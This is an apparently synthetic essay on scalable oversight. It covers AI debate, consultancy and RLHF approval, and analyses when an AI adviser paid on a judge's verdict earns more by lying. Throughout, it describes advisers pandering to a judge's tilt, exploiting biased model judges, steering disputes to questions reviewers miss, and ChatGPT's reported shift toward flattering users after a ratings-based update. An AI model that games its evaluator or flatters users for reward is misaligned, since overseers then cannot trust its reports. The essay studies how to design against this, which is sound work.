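# Paying Advisers on a Verdict They Influence: Debate, Recursive Oversight and Truthful Reporting When the Judge Can Err

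## Advisers paid on a verdict they help to form

People often rely on someone who knows more than they do. A house buyer asks a surveyor about the roof, and a programmer asks an AI system whether a long code change is safe to run. Sometimes the expert's reward depends on what the other person concludes, which depends partly on what the expert said. The expert may then earn at least as much by leading that person to a wrong conclusion as by leading them to the right one.

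An *adviser* is a person or AI system that reports to a judge and whose reward depends on the judge's verdict. The *judge*, or evaluator, can be a human, another model or a mechanical procedure. The *label* is the recorded answer used to score the adviser, and in the simplest arrangements it is the verdict itself. The question is when truthful advice still earns the adviser the highest reward.

AI safety researchers study this question as part of scalable oversight. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022), from the AI company Anthropic, defines scalable oversight as the problem of supervising systems that may outperform their supervisors on most skills relevant to the task. Reading the output more carefully does not solve this problem. Evaluating everything an autonomous AI agent produces takes some human judgment and, as *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*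 (2026) points out, would be very difficult even for an expert. The judge therefore needs help, most likely from another AI system or from the one being judged.

### Approval, consultancy and debate

Developers already train models on approval. Human labellers rank a model's outputs, and the ranking serves as the training signal, as *A Survey of Large Language Models* (2023) describes. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the model writes responses to a prompt, the company rates them according to a set of reward signals, and an update makes higher-rated responses more likely. One signal in an April 2025 update was thumbs-up and thumbs-down data from ChatGPT users. Here the model is the adviser, the user is the judge, and the thumbs-up or thumbs-down is the label. The user's opinion of the answer comes largely from reading it. The general method is called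 reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), or from AI feedback (RLAIF) when a model does the judging.

Consultancy is a controlled experimental version of this situation. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, assigned a single AI system one of two answers, the right one half the time. The system argued for its answer while a judge model questioned it, and the judge then chose between the two answers. The researchers meant this to simulate a worst-case variant of RLHF, in which the people giving feedback cannot tell correct answers from incorrect ones.

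Debate adds an opponent. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes a game in which two agents see a question, state their answers (which may be the same), and take turns making short statements until a limit. A human then decides who won. In the paper's example, the question is where to go on vacation. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali, which is warmer. Alice replies that the judge's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that an expedited one takes two weeks. Each statement changes the decision the judge would have made just before it, which is how the game is supposed to work.

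The debate reward is *zero-sum*, meaning that whatever one debater gains, the other loses. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, used a similar reward. If a fraction r of the judge's votes favour the debater who wrote a solution, that debater earns r and the critic earns 1 − r. The two rewards add up to one instead of zero, but this doesn't change either side's incentives. Debate is attractive mainly because it gives a liar's opponent something to gain from exposing the lie. The proposal rests on the claim of Irving and colleagues that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", though they call this an empirical matter for any particular setting.

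### Where advice should have influence and where it should not

In *Beyond Self-Resolution*, Della Penna (2026) distinguishes the influence of advice on the decision from its influence on the label that determines the adviser's own pay.

Della Penna's running example is a marketplace where a client wants to move a production system to new infrastructure. Providers send in plans, forecasts and claims about their skills, and the client picks one provider. That choice belongs to the *public record*, which is whatever the client decides after reading all the advice. A good proposal should affect it. Later someone has to determine whether the migration succeeded and pay accordingly. If a single call to a language model reads the proposals, chooses the winner, decides whether the work succeeded and sets the payment, then a provider can raise its own grade by writing persuasively. His rule is that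 the report may serve as evidence for the decision but "must not write its own answer key". Hidden tests or a later audit would supply a label from a separate source.

This separation is harder to achieve in consultancy and plain debate, because the verdict is both the decision and the label. A designer who stops the advice from affecting the label also stops it from informing the judge. The amount and kind of influence therefore matter a great deal.

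Even a clean label does not solve every problem. A provider scored on the accuracy of its forecasts may also want the contract itself. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) shows that a debater with several winning arguments can choose the ones that also convey something extra to the judge, without reducing its chance of winning. A reward attached to the verdict therefore does not control what else the judge takes away from the exchange.

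### Error, tilt and influence

A judge can make random errors, which might not recur if it were asked again. Averaging repeated judgments reduces these errors, as Kenton and colleagues did in the 2026 training study when they sampled their judge model eight times on every exchange and used the average as the reward. Repetition doesn't correct a mistake the judge makes every time. According to *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, a post from the UK's AI Security Institute, a procedure that consults a human can overcome random noise by asking often enough, but it has to ask different questions where the human is systematically wrong.

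A *tilt* is a systematic error that exists before the adviser has said anything, and an adviser can pander to it. The classic treatment is an economics paper, Prendergast's *A Theory of "Yes Men"* (1993), which showed that workers have an incentive to conform to their supervisor's opinion when their pay depends on the supervisor's subjective evaluation. The blog post *Why Yes Men* explains the mechanism with the example of a boss who has a rough estimate of some number and asks an employee to work out a better one. If nobody will ever learn the true number, the boss can reward the employee only for coming close to the boss's own estimate. An employee who can guess that estimate has a reason to shade the report towards it.

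Human judges of AI output are biased too. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues warn in *Confirmation Bias* that evaluators' biases can lead to systematic errors. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) designed the test questions in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* around the same concern. For example, someone who believes that supersonic airliners never existed will more readily accept that American policy in the 1970s dealt with exploratory research than that it constrained an existing market, which gives the debater arguing for the first, incorrect answer an initial advantage.

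Model judges are often biased towards superficial features, such as length or the order of the answers. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026), a measure of bias towards answers padded with innocuous text fell from 0.547 for a very small judge model to about 0.13 for stronger ones. Juries made of copies of the small model helped little because the copies mostly made the same mistakes, with an error correlation of at least 0.94 on one of the benchmarks.

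Influence, in the strict sense, is the change that the advice itself makes to the verdict. The passport remark is an example of good influence. Influence becomes a problem when a false argument moves the judge further than a true one would. This can happen when an adviser conceals evidence. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes that in an earlier experiment with human consultants, many of the judge's errors arose because the consultant obscured the relevant evidence.

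### A worked example

Suppose an adviser knows which of two possible answers to a question is right. It argues for one of them and earns 1 if the verdict agrees with its advice and 0 otherwise, so its expected pay is its chance of winning. The figures below are invented to show the arithmetic.

| Situation | Judge alone is right | A true pitch adds | A false pitch adds | Truth wins | Falsehood wins |
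|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound judge, equal influence | 70% | 15 points | 15 points | 85% | 45% |
| Tilted judge, equal influence | 45% | 15 points | 15 points | 60% | 70% |
| Sound judge, unequal influence | 60% | 5 points | 35 points | 65% | 75% |

Unaided, the sound judge picks the wrong answer 30% of the time. With equal influence, an adviser who argues for the wrong answer raises that to 45%, but lying still pays far less than telling the truth. The tilted judge picks the wrong answer 55% of the time unaided, so the same 15-point increase brings its error rate to 70%. In the last row, the unaided judge does better than chance, but arguing for the wrong answer is worth seven times as much as arguing for the right one.

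In general, write p for the chance that the judge alone is right, t for what a true pitch adds and f for what a false one adds. Truth pays p + t and falsehood pays 1 − p + f. The advantage of truth is therefore

(2p − 1) + (t − f).

Equal influence cancels out of this sum, so it does no harm by itself, and it raises the accuracy of a judge with a truthful adviser from 70% to 85%. A tilt makes the first bracket negative, and unequal influence can make the second bracket negative enough to outweigh a sound judge. Plain noise pulls p towards one half, which shrinks the advantage of truth without reversing it.

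So the two cases need different remedies. In the unequal case, removing all influence makes truth pay better again, 60% against 40%. With the tilted judge, falsehood still wins without any influence, 55% against 45%, because the adviser never needed to persuade anyone. Irving and colleagues described a version of this problem in 2018. They expected skilled debaters to try to influence the judge's biases, and thought this would help if such biases are easier to reduce than to amplify, and hurt otherwise.

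Equal influence is harmless only while the chances of winning have room to rise. If each pitch adds 70 points with the sound judge, both sides win every time, and an adviser has no reason to prefer the truth. A second problem, which I think is more serious in practice, is that the sum must be positive on each question, because an adviser can choose its answer question by question. A judge who is right 90% of the time on half the questions and 30% on the rest is right 60% of the time on average, but an adviser who can tell the halves apart will lie on the second half. Training may well lead advisers to such questions. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) argues that optimisation concentrates an AI system's mistakes among those that human reviewers are least likely to catch. Debaters can also steer a dispute towards questions that the judge would rarely meet otherwise.

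### What it means for truth to pay

A payment scheme is *incentive compatible* when truthful reporting earns at least as much as any other report. The strength of this requirement depends on what the adviser may assume about everyone else. *Mechanisms for Making Crowds Truthful* (2014) requires honesty to be a *Nash equilibrium*, a combination of strategies in which nobody gains by changing their own strategy alone, so honesty must be the best reply when everyone else is honest. It also requires honesty to earn more than lying by a margin that covers whatever an adviser could gain from outside the scheme by lying. *The Model Selection Curse* (2018) deals with a single person reporting to a statistician, and requires that misreporting never help, whatever that person believes about the true model. With several players, the strongest requirement is that honesty be a *dominant strategy*, one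 that is best whatever the others do. A debater can then be honest without guessing whether its opponent is, whereas in an equilibrium honesty may be its best strategy only if the opponent is honest too.

When the report is a probability, the standard tool is a *proper scoring rule*, a payment under which stating one's true probability maximises the expected payment. The Brier rule charges the squared distance between the forecast and the outcome, counting 1 if the event happens and 0 if not. For an adviser who believes that rain is 70% likely, the expected charges are:

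- saying 70%: 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21
- saying 100%: 0.7 × 0² + 0.3 × 1² = 0.30

Exaggeration costs the adviser money, provided the forecast does not affect the rain. Della Penna gives a small example in which the forecast does affect the outcome. The outcome is a fair coin toss, but a forecast above 50% moves the chance of heads towards the forecast. An honest forecast of 50% has an average penalty of 0.25. A forecast of 60% that makes the coin land heads 60% of the time has an average penalty of 0.24, so the adviser does better by misreporting.

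*Total variation*, a distance between probability distributions, measures how far a report has moved a label. It is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. For two coins, it is the difference in their chances of heads, which is 0.10 in the example above. In the table, a pitch moves the verdict by 0.15 under equal influence, and a false pitch moves it by 0.35 in the last row. Della Penna uses this distance to work out how much influence advisers can have over the label and still report truthfully.

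### What the evidence can show

Theorems about debate usually replace the human judge with an algorithm. Irving and colleagues used a judge that runs in polynomial time, meaning that its work grows at a manageable rate with the size of the question, and asked which questions perfect debaters could get it to decide correctly. Such a result holds for every question in its class, but only if the judge behaves as assumed, and experiments are needed to find out whether people do.

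Experimenters need questions whose answers they know but their judges do not. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* proposed tasks that human specialists can do but unaided laypeople cannot. Another common method is to give the debaters a text that the judge cannot see, which substitutes a gap in knowledge for a gap in reasoning ability.

Most of these experiments report the judge's accuracy. In consultancy with sides assigned at random, accuracy is the average of how often truth wins and how often falsehood loses, which is 70% for the first row of the table and 45% for each of the others. Accuracy above one half therefore means that arguing for the truth pays better on average over the questions asked, but not necessarily on each one. Carro and colleagues also measured human judges' opinions before they read a debate, and the judges picked the right one of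 two statements only 41.3% of the time. That is partly by design, since about half the judges began from a false general belief, but it makes the tilted judge in the table look less contrived.

Many studies only prompt a model to persuade and never reward it for succeeding. Kenton and colleagues acknowledged in 2024 that the theory gives guarantees only for debaters whose training on the judge's signal has converged, so accuracy with prompted debaters is a proxy. Training studies address the question more directly. In the 2026 work of Kenton and colleagues, the judge's votes set the reward and the true answers were used only for measurement (apart from one comparison run), so it is possible to see when reward rises while accuracy falls. This method is limited to tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) acknowledges that testing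 whether debate gives a weaker judge a more accurate signal in verifiable domains is narrower than testing whether debate training produces honest systems.

Deployed systems provide less controlled evidence. OpenAI found that its April 2025 update had made ChatGPT noticeably more inclined to flatter and agree with users, and thought that a new signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had probably contributed. This evidence has an advantage over laboratory studies because it involves real users and a real reward. But OpenAI had changed several things at once, and its account does not isolate how much of the shift came from the ratings.

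## How much influence over the verdict truthful advice can survive

The worked example above shows whether an adviser earns more by telling the truth on one question with one judge. Della Penna looks for a general limit on the adviser's influence, below which truthful advice earns the most whatever form the influence takes. His single-author preprint of July 2026 reports no experiments, so its claims rest on its proofs. The central inequality holds and takes only a few lines to prove. How much protection it gives depends on what the designer counts as influence, and the definitions leave the designer a lot of freedom to decide that.

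### The condition

Suppose a company asks an AI reviewer whether a code change is faulty or fine. The company reads the reviewer's answer, called its *report*, then decides whether to merge the change and enters that decision in the public record. The reviewer earns 1 if its report matches the change's label, "faulty" or "fine", and 0 if it doesn't.

The *reference label* is the label the company would use if money were no object, such as the finding of an outside auditor who never sees the report. It may depend on the public record, other advisers' reports and outside data, but once these are fixed, the reviewer's own report must not affect it. The *operational label* is the label that determines the payment, such as the opinion of a cheap judge model that has read the report.

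Four quantities enter the condition:

- The truthful margin m is the least expected score that the adviser loses by reporting falsely when the reference label settles its pay. Suppose that in the closest case the reviewer ever meets, its evidence implies a 60% chance that the auditor will find the change faulty. The true report earns 0.6 and the false one 0.4, so m = 0.2.
- The decision interest D is the most the adviser can gain, outside its score, by steering the decision. Perhaps the reviewer's owner benefits slightly whenever a change goes through, which makes D = 0.05.
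- The label sensitivity L is the range over which the payment can vary with the label, here from 0 to 1, so L = 1.
- The leakage ε is the largest total variation distance between the operational and reference labels, given the public record, over every report and everything the advisers might know.

Truthful advice is strictly the best choice if

m > D + 2Lε.

With the reviewer's numbers, 0.2 must exceed 0.05 + 2ε, so ε must be below 0.075. The judge model's chance of calling a change fine must therefore differ from the auditor's by less than 7.5 percentage points, in every case and after every report.

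The paper uses γ for the margin before subtracting D when it states the condition in the abstract, but for the margin after subtracting D in the main theorem. Carrying a value of γ from one to the other will therefore count D twice or leave it out. Here, m always means the margin before subtracting D.

### The proof

The proof first shows that replacing one label distribution with another at total variation distance ε changes the expected payment by at most Lε. One label can be drawn from each distribution so that the two labels differ with probability ε. The payments are the same when the labels agree and differ by at most L when they don't.

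1. Let T be what a true report earns on the reference label. On the operational label it earns at least T − Lε.
2. Let F be what a false report earns on the reference label. On the operational label it earns at most F + Lε.
3. The true report therefore leads by at least T − F − 2Lε in pay, and T − F is at least m.
4. The false report can bring in at most D from outside. Truth leads overall by at least m − D − 2Lε, which is positive whenever the condition holds.

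The two reports may lead the company to different decisions, which complicates comparing them. Della Penna therefore compares the labels separately for each possible public record and then averages over the records that each report would produce. This works because swapping the labels changes only the payment, not the decision or what the adviser gains from it.

The theorem assumes that the other advisers report truthfully. An adviser doesn't have to guess what the others know, but it does have to trust them to report it, so honesty is an equilibrium but not a dominant strategy. The result doesn't cover advisers who collude or several advisers with the same owner. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, because truthful reporting stays best at any ε if the payment doesn't depend on the features of the label that the adviser can change.

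### Why the two cannot shrink

The proof counts the full Lε twice, once against the honest adviser and once in favour of the dishonest one. Della Penna gives an example in which both effects occur in full. The reference label is a fair coin toss between yes and no, so an honest forecast is 50%. The payment rule pays 1 for any forecast above 50% if the label is yes, and 1 for any other forecast if the label is no. Every report therefore earns 0.5 on average when paid on the reference label.

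Now suppose the judge has a tilt and answers yes 60% of the time, whatever the adviser writes, so ε = 0.1. The honest forecast of 50% counts as a no and earns 0.4, while a pandering forecast of 60% earns 0.6. The gap of 0.2 equals 2Lε exactly, because the tilt lowers the honest adviser's earnings by 0.1 and raises the panderer's by 0.1.

In a variant, the judge is fair unless the adviser forecasts above 50%, in which case it answers yes 60% of the time. Honesty then earns 0.5 and the false forecast 0.6, a gap of only Lε. So a standing tilt can cause twice the loss that influence of the same size does, and ε does not distinguish them. A designer can isolate influence by measuring how far the label moves between any two of the adviser's reports, and the loss is then at most Lε. But that loss is measured against the label an honest report would have produced, and if the judge has a tilt, lying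 may already earn more than honesty on that label.

The coin example is a little contrived, since the margin on the reference label is zero and an honest 50% counts as a no. The code reviewer shows that the bound is just as exact with a positive margin. Suppose the judge model leans towards "fine" by ε, and the true answer is "faulty":

| ε | Truth earns | Falsehood earns in score | Falsehood with D added |
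|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.600 | 0.400 | 0.450 |
| 0.05 | 0.550 | 0.450 | 0.500 |
| 0.075 | 0.525 | 0.475 | 0.525 |
| 0.10 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.550 |
| 0.12 | 0.480 | 0.520 | 0.570 |

Truth and falsehood tie at 0.075, which is where the condition puts the limit.

Influence does less harm under other payment rules. In the earlier Brier example, a forecast that moved the fair coin's chances by ε = 0.1 gained only ε² = 0.01, whereas the general bound allows for a loss of up to 0.2. The gain is small because an honest 50% forecast incurs a penalty of 0.25 whichever way the coin lands, so changing the coin's chances does not by itself reduce the penalty.

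That protection holds only at even odds. If the true chance is 70% and a forecast of 80% raises it to 80%, the expected penalty falls from 0.21 to 0.16, a gain of 0.05. In general, raising a chance p by ε and forecasting the result gains (2p − 1)ε + ε². The first term dominates away from p = 0.5, so I wouldn't take much comfort from the gain being only ε² at even odds.

### Raising the pay

An employer who suspects an adviser of serving outside interests might simply pay more for accuracy. If every score payment grows by a factor c, then m and L grow by the same factor while D stays where it was. The condition becomes

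c(m − 2Lε) > D.

When the bracket is positive, high enough pay always makes truth more rewarding than falsehood. Suppose the reviewer's outside interest in falsehood is 0.3 and ε is 0.05. The bracket is then 0.1, so the pay has to more than triple. At four times the original pay, truth earns 2.2 and falsehood earns 2.1 (1.8 in score plus 0.3 from outside).

At ε = 0.12 the bracket is −0.04, and no increase in pay helps. With the original D of 0.05, falsehood leads by 0.09 at the original pay, by 0.13 at double pay and by 0.45 at ten times the pay. A larger score can outweigh an outside interest because that interest is separate from the score. But an adviser gains from influencing the judge through the score, so a larger score also increases that gain. Even in the favourable case, D has to be independent of the pay. If a vendor's contracts grow along with the fees for its advice, D grows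 too and multiplying the pay achieves nothing.

Bergemann, Koh and Morris (2026), in *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control*, reach a similar result about outside interests. Their agents have private preferences and capabilities, and each agent reports its own. The designer scores each report by how well the beliefs that go with it predict the other agents' reports. If M is the most an agent could gain by lying, and δ is the least it would lose in score before any scaling, then multiplying the scores by M/δ or more makes truth the best reply. This is the condition above with ε set to zero, since an agent in their model cannot alter the reports it is scored against. The assumptions are strong: the designer knows what each type of agent believes about the others, those beliefs differ between types, and rewards can be as large as the designer likes at no cost. The paper calls the result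 a benchmark. An agent that could talk to its peers before they reported would bring leakage back, and a large enough reward would then no longer guarantee truthful reports.

### Random audits

The company can also meet the condition by using the auditor some of the time. Suppose it settles a random fraction q of cases on the reference label and the rest on the judge model's opinion. The leakage is then (1 − q)ε. For the reviewer at ε = 0.12, (1 − q) × 0.12 must be below 0.075, so q must exceed 37.5%. At exactly 37.5%, truth and falsehood both earn 0.525, counting the outside gain.

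Reaching the threshold can be expensive. If the auditor costs 100 per case and the judge model 2, the average cost at the threshold is 38.75. Auditing fewer cases saves money but doesn't guarantee truthful reports. With 20% of cases audited, the reviewer still earns 0.546 for a false report and 0.504 for a true one, so it keeps lying. Della Penna concludes that a company should either buy enough independence to make the truth pay better or not pay for advice in this way at all.

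That conclusion is too strong if the company can also change the pay. Auditing a quarter of the cases reduces the leakage to 0.09, which is still too high at the original pay, but the bracket m − 2Lε is now 0.02. Raising the pay to more than two and a half times its original level is then enough to keep the advice truthful. Higher pay can work once the audits make the bracket positive, which in this example happens when about 17% of cases are audited.

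The audit lottery has to be independent of the case, the report and the decision. Suppose the company audits every change to its payment system and nothing else, and these are 37.5% of all changes. The average audit rate is at the threshold, but a reviewer that knows the policy will tell the truth about the payment system and lie about everything else. A company that announced before each report whether it would audit the case would have the same problem. Della Penna suggests committing in advance to a public source of random numbers, which the adviser's report cannot affect.

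Dependence on the report isn't always harmful. If the company knew that its judge model leaned towards "fine", it could send only the reports of "fine" to the auditor. In the reviewer's closest case, the true report, "faulty", would still earn 0.48 from the judge model, while the false one would earn 0.45 (0.40 from the auditor plus 0.05 from outside), so the reviewer would do better to tell the truth. The theorem doesn't cover this scheme, which works only because the company knows which way the judge leans. If the company had the direction wrong, it would audit the honest reports instead of the false ones.

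### Evaluators with preferences of their own

Random audits need a reference label. Bergemann and colleagues also study a case without one, in which a biased evaluator decides how to reward a more capable system. The system picks a number. The human wants it to equal θ, a fact between 0 and 1 that only the system can see, and the human's loss is the squared distance between the number and θ. The system would prefer θ + b. A weaker AI monitor, which knows b but not θ, would prefer θ + w.

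If the monitor is free to set any reward, it chooses one that leads the system to pick θ + w, so the system's choice is off by the monitor's full bias, w, whatever the system's own bias. With w = 0.1, the monitor reduces the human's loss from 0.09 to 0.01 when the system's own bias is 0.3, but raises it from 0 to 0.01 when the system has no bias.

The designer can solve this by restricting the monitor to a menu of reward schedules, one for each bias the system might have. Each schedule cancels the bias it is meant for. If the monitor has misstated the system's bias, the schedule also makes an extreme number, far outside the sensible range, attractive to the system. Suppose the monitor understates the bias by 0.1. In most cases the system's choices shift upwards by 0.1, which a monitor with w = 0.1 likes. But when θ is in the top tenth of its range, the system jumps to the extreme number,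 and the monitor loses more from this than it gains from the upward shift. The monitor therefore does best by naming the true bias, and the system then picks θ. The designer only needs to know an upper limit on the size of w. For a limit of 0.1, extreme numbers of 1.6 and −0.6 are far enough out.

This scheme removes a tilt that no increase in pay could overcome, but it works only if the tilt is a preference. The monitor chooses the right schedule because it would dislike the consequences of a wrong one. A judge model that overrates long answers or misses a certain kind of bug is making a mistake, and the prospect of bad outcomes won't correct it. The monitor must also know the system's bias exactly, which is hard for a weak model monitoring a strong one.

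### The ghost reference

Many arrangements have no auditor and no declared reference label. A company that has consulted only one judge model has nothing to compare that judge's opinions with. For such cases, Della Penna proposes what he calls a ghost reference. The company runs the same judge again, changing only the paid adviser's report, which it replaces with one drawn at random from a distribution it fixed beforehand. The label from this second run cannot depend on what the adviser wrote.

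Suppose the judge model, for a particular change, answers "fine" 70% of the time after reading a report of "fine", and 30% of the time after reading "faulty". The largest distance between the labels that any two reports produce is 0.4. The paper calls this distance the intrinsic leakage, and calculating it requires no reference label. If the ghost report is "fine" half the time and "faulty" half the time, the ghost label is "fine" 50% of the time, and each real report moves the label by 0.2. If the ghost report is always "fine", the ghost label is "fine" 70% of the time, and a real report of "faulty" moves it by 0.4.

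The ghost reference's leakage is at most 0.4, because its label is an average of labels that lie at most 0.4 apart. No reference can have leakage below 0.2, because every percentage is at least 20 points away from either 30% or 70%. The same reasoning works for any judge, so a ghost reference has at most twice the leakage of the best possible reference.

From this Della Penna concludes that "there are no unfactorized mechanisms, only unmeasured ones." He likens the result to the revelation principle, the economic theorem that a designer loses nothing by considering only schemes in which people report their private information directly. The comparison is too strong, because the ghost controls ε but not m. For example, a judge model might ignore the report and lean towards "fine" by 0.12. Replacing the report then has no effect, so the ghost label matches the operational label and ε is zero.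 But on that label the true report earns 0.48 and the false one 0.52, so m is −0.04. The judge's bias has moved from ε into m, and the company cannot detect it by running the same judge again.

*Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (2020) applied a similar idea earlier to reinforcement learning. Its agent learns from feedback on a query action, which it samples independently of the action it takes. Tampering with the feedback is not reinforced, because the feedback at that moment concerns an unrelated action. As above, random sampling breaks the link between what the agent does and how the evaluator scores it, but an evaluator that consistently prefers the wrong actions will still reward them.

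### What the public record contains

The most serious weakness in the definition of leakage is that it compares the two labels *given the public record*, and the designer decides what goes into that record. The condition is reasonable, because advice is supposed to change the decision, and a definition that counted every such change as contamination would treat useful advice as a fault. But if the record includes the judge's verdict and the adviser's pay depends on that verdict, as in consultancy and plain debate, then fixing the record fixes the verdict, and the verdict can serve as its own reference label. The two labels then coincide, and ε is exactly zero, however strongly the adviser swayed the judge.

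This follows directly from the definitions and doesn't contradict the theorem. A false report and a true one produce different records, and therefore different reference labels, and m compares what the two reports earn. The effect of the adviser's steering is therefore included in m, which alone has to account for it.

The three judges in the first section's table show how much it matters what goes in the record. We can either leave the verdict out of the record and use the unaided judge's verdict as the reference label, or put the actual verdict in the record. L is 1 and D is 0 throughout.

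| Judge | Truth's actual lead | Verdict outside the record | Verdict in the record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound, equal influence | 0.40 | m = 0.40, ε = 0.15 | m = 0.40, ε = 0 |
| Tilted, equal influence | −0.10 | m = −0.10, ε = 0.15 | m = −0.10, ε = 0 |
| Sound, unequal influence | −0.10 | m = 0.20, ε = 0.35 | m = −0.10, ε = 0 |

In the last row, the adviser, judge and pay are the same under both sets of accounts, and lying pays 0.10 more than telling the truth. One set shows a large positive margin outweighed by leakage, while the other shows a negative margin and no leakage. A company using the second set could truthfully advertise zero leakage even though its advisers were lying. A figure for ε therefore means little unless the reader knows what the record contains.

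Della Penna acknowledges part of this. He assigns any effect of the decision on the label to the margin, and his results on proper scoring rules also assume what he calls action-neutrality, which means that the adviser's report must not change the overall distribution of the reference label. A verdict that the judge forms after reading the report normally violates this assumption. So the results that would give a positive m do not apply to consultancy or plain debate, where the designer most needs one.

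A positive margin requires a label that carries information about the truth, and a verdict that mostly repeats the advice is a poor measure of the truth. Bergemann and colleagues sort reward schemes by what the designer can measure. Rewards are futile if the designer can measure neither what the agent did nor the state of the world. If the designer can measure the state exactly, scores can elicit everything the agent knows about it, but not the agent's preferences or capabilities.

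Scoring advisers against real outcomes doesn't always solve the problem either, because a decision can determine which outcomes are observed. Suppose an adviser forecasts the chances of two projects, the client picks the one with the better forecast, and the Brier rule scores only the forecast for that project. The adviser knows that project A has a 70% chance of success and project B a 5% chance. Honest forecasts lead the client to pick A, with an expected penalty of 0.21. If the adviser instead claims that A has a 1% chance, the client picks B, and the honest 5% forecast for B has an expected penalty of only 0.0475. The lie about A is not penalised because nobody tries A. Della Penna cites a 2010 result by Othman and Sandholm that no symmetric scoring rule avoids this difficulty when the client always picks the option with the best forecast. Known solutions include giving every option some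 chance of selection, which means the client must sometimes knowingly choose a bad project.

The margin can also shrink when no adviser has much influence. In one family of cases in the paper, several advisers receive independent signals about the same fact, and the record follows the majority of their reports. If the payments depend only on the record and the true answer, a false report matters only when the other advisers split evenly. If the payments also have a range of 1, m cannot exceed the chance of an even split. When each signal is right 70% of the time, that chance is 42% with three advisers, 10% with eleven, 3% with twenty-one and about 0.14% with fifty-one. In a group that large, each adviser has almost no influence over the verdict and therefore almost nothing to lose by lying. Paying each adviser on a label built from the others' reports avoids this dilution.

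### Finely graded reports

The condition also fails when the adviser can report any probability it likes and either D or ε is positive. The margin m is the lower limit on how much a false report reduces the adviser's expected pay, and here that limit is zero. Under the Brier rule, a forecast that is off by h lowers expected pay by h², so saying 71% instead of 70% lowers it by 0.0001, and smaller exaggerations bring the loss arbitrarily close to zero.

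Taken literally, then, the theorem protects truthful reporting only if the number of distinct reports is limited. The paper's procedure could limit it, because the institution converts each report into an official record of its claims before anyone uses it, and treats reports with the same record as the same report. If the official forecasts and the adviser's possible beliefs both come in steps of ten percentage points, the smallest lie costs the adviser 0.01. With L = 1 and no outside interest, ε must then stay below 0.005, or half a percentage point. Larger steps would allow more leakage but convey less of what the adviser knows.

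Under some scoring rules, such as the logarithmic rule, no positive leakage is small enough for advice to stay truthful. The logarithmic rule pays the logarithm of the probability that the forecast gave to what happened, so the penalty grows without limit as that probability approaches zero, and L is infinite. Restricting forecasts to between 1% and 99% brings L down to about 4.6, more than four times its value under the Brier rule.

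Lovén and Tarkoma (2026), in *The Endogeneity of Miscalibration*, ask whether the principal can make the right decision without truthful reports. Their agent reports the chance that an action will succeed. It receives a proper score once the outcome is known, and it also values permission to act. They prove that whenever perfect screening is possible, the approval rule that serves the principal best gives some agents a reason to misreport. But the size of the exaggeration is predictable, so the principal can allow for it by raising the approval threshold.

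Suppose the principal wants to approve any action with at least a 50% chance of success, and approval is worth as much to the agent as 0.04 of Brier score. The principal should then set the bar at 70%, because an agent who believes 50% and claims 70% loses 0.2² = 0.04 in expected score, which equals the value of approval. An agent who believes 45% would lose 0.0625, so it doesn't exaggerate. One who believes 60% loses only 0.01, so it claims 70% and gets approval. The principal approves exactly the right actions even though every agent with a belief between 50% and 70% has exaggerated. But it can no longer tell a 55% chance from a 68% one, because both are reported as 70%.

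The principal has to know what approval is worth to the agent. If the true value is 0.09, a bar at 70% lets through every agent whose belief is 40% or higher. Above 0.25 no bar works, because even an agent whose belief is slightly below 50% gains more from approval than it loses by claiming certainty. The method also needs an outcome that the report cannot affect. It can therefore handle an outside interest of known size D, but not an adviser who can influence the label.

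## Paying on a label that the adviser does not write

A company that asks five AI reviewers about a code change may have no auditor to say which of them was right. It can still pay each reviewer according to what the other four said. This leave-one-out label uses everything except the reviewer's own report, so the reviewer cannot write any of it. But each reviewer now has to guess what the others will say, and the best guess isn't always the truth.

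### Matching the other reviewers

Suppose half of all changes are faulty, and each reviewer independently forms the right impression of a change 70% of the time. The company pays a reviewer 1 for matching the majority of the other four and 0 otherwise, tossing a coin if the four tie. When the other four are honest, their majority is right 78.4% of the time. An honest reviewer matches that majority when both are right or both are wrong, which happens 61.4% of the time. A reviewer who reports the opposite of its impression matches the majority 38.6% of the time. Honesty is therefore a Nash equilibrium, with a truthful margin of about 0.23.

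It isn't the only equilibrium. If all five reviewers always answer "fine", each of them earns 1 and the company learns nothing.

The honest equilibrium can also disappear. Suppose that only 10% of changes are faulty. A reviewer whose impression is "faulty" should still think the change is probably fine, because false alarms outnumber real faults, and should expect an honest majority of the others to say "fine" two-thirds of the time. It therefore earns more by saying "fine" too. Lehmann (2025) gives another example in *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth*, a review of more than 25 such payment schemes. In this example, a game rewards two players for putting the same label on a picture. A player who recognises an Iberian lynx does better to write "lynx", because the other player probably won't know the species.

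A combined estimate from many people makes a better reference than a single peer, because individual errors partly cancel. Lehmann describes a randomised trial in which 1,284 online recruits made forecasts. Recruits who were told they would earn most by predicting the forecasts of a proven team were significantly more accurate than recruits with no reward for accuracy. The recruits could not influence the proven team, so the trial supports paying people against a good reference more than it supports paying peers against one another. Lehmann considers the evidence for these schemes as a whole too weak to recommend their use yet, mainly because people find the rules hard to understand. That difficulty may matter less for AI systems in training, since training reinforces whatever behaviour gets more reward, even if the system doesn't understand the rules.

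### The shared record and the size of the crowd

Della Penna compares the leave-one-out label with payment on the shared public record. As the previous section explained, advisers whose pay depends only on that record and the true answer have less to lose by lying as their number grows. His model has two hidden facts, each with its own group of advisers. For signals that are right 70% of the time and payments with a range of 1, his formulas give these margins:

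| Advisers per fact | Shared record (upper bound) | Leave-one-out label |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.42 | 0.16 |
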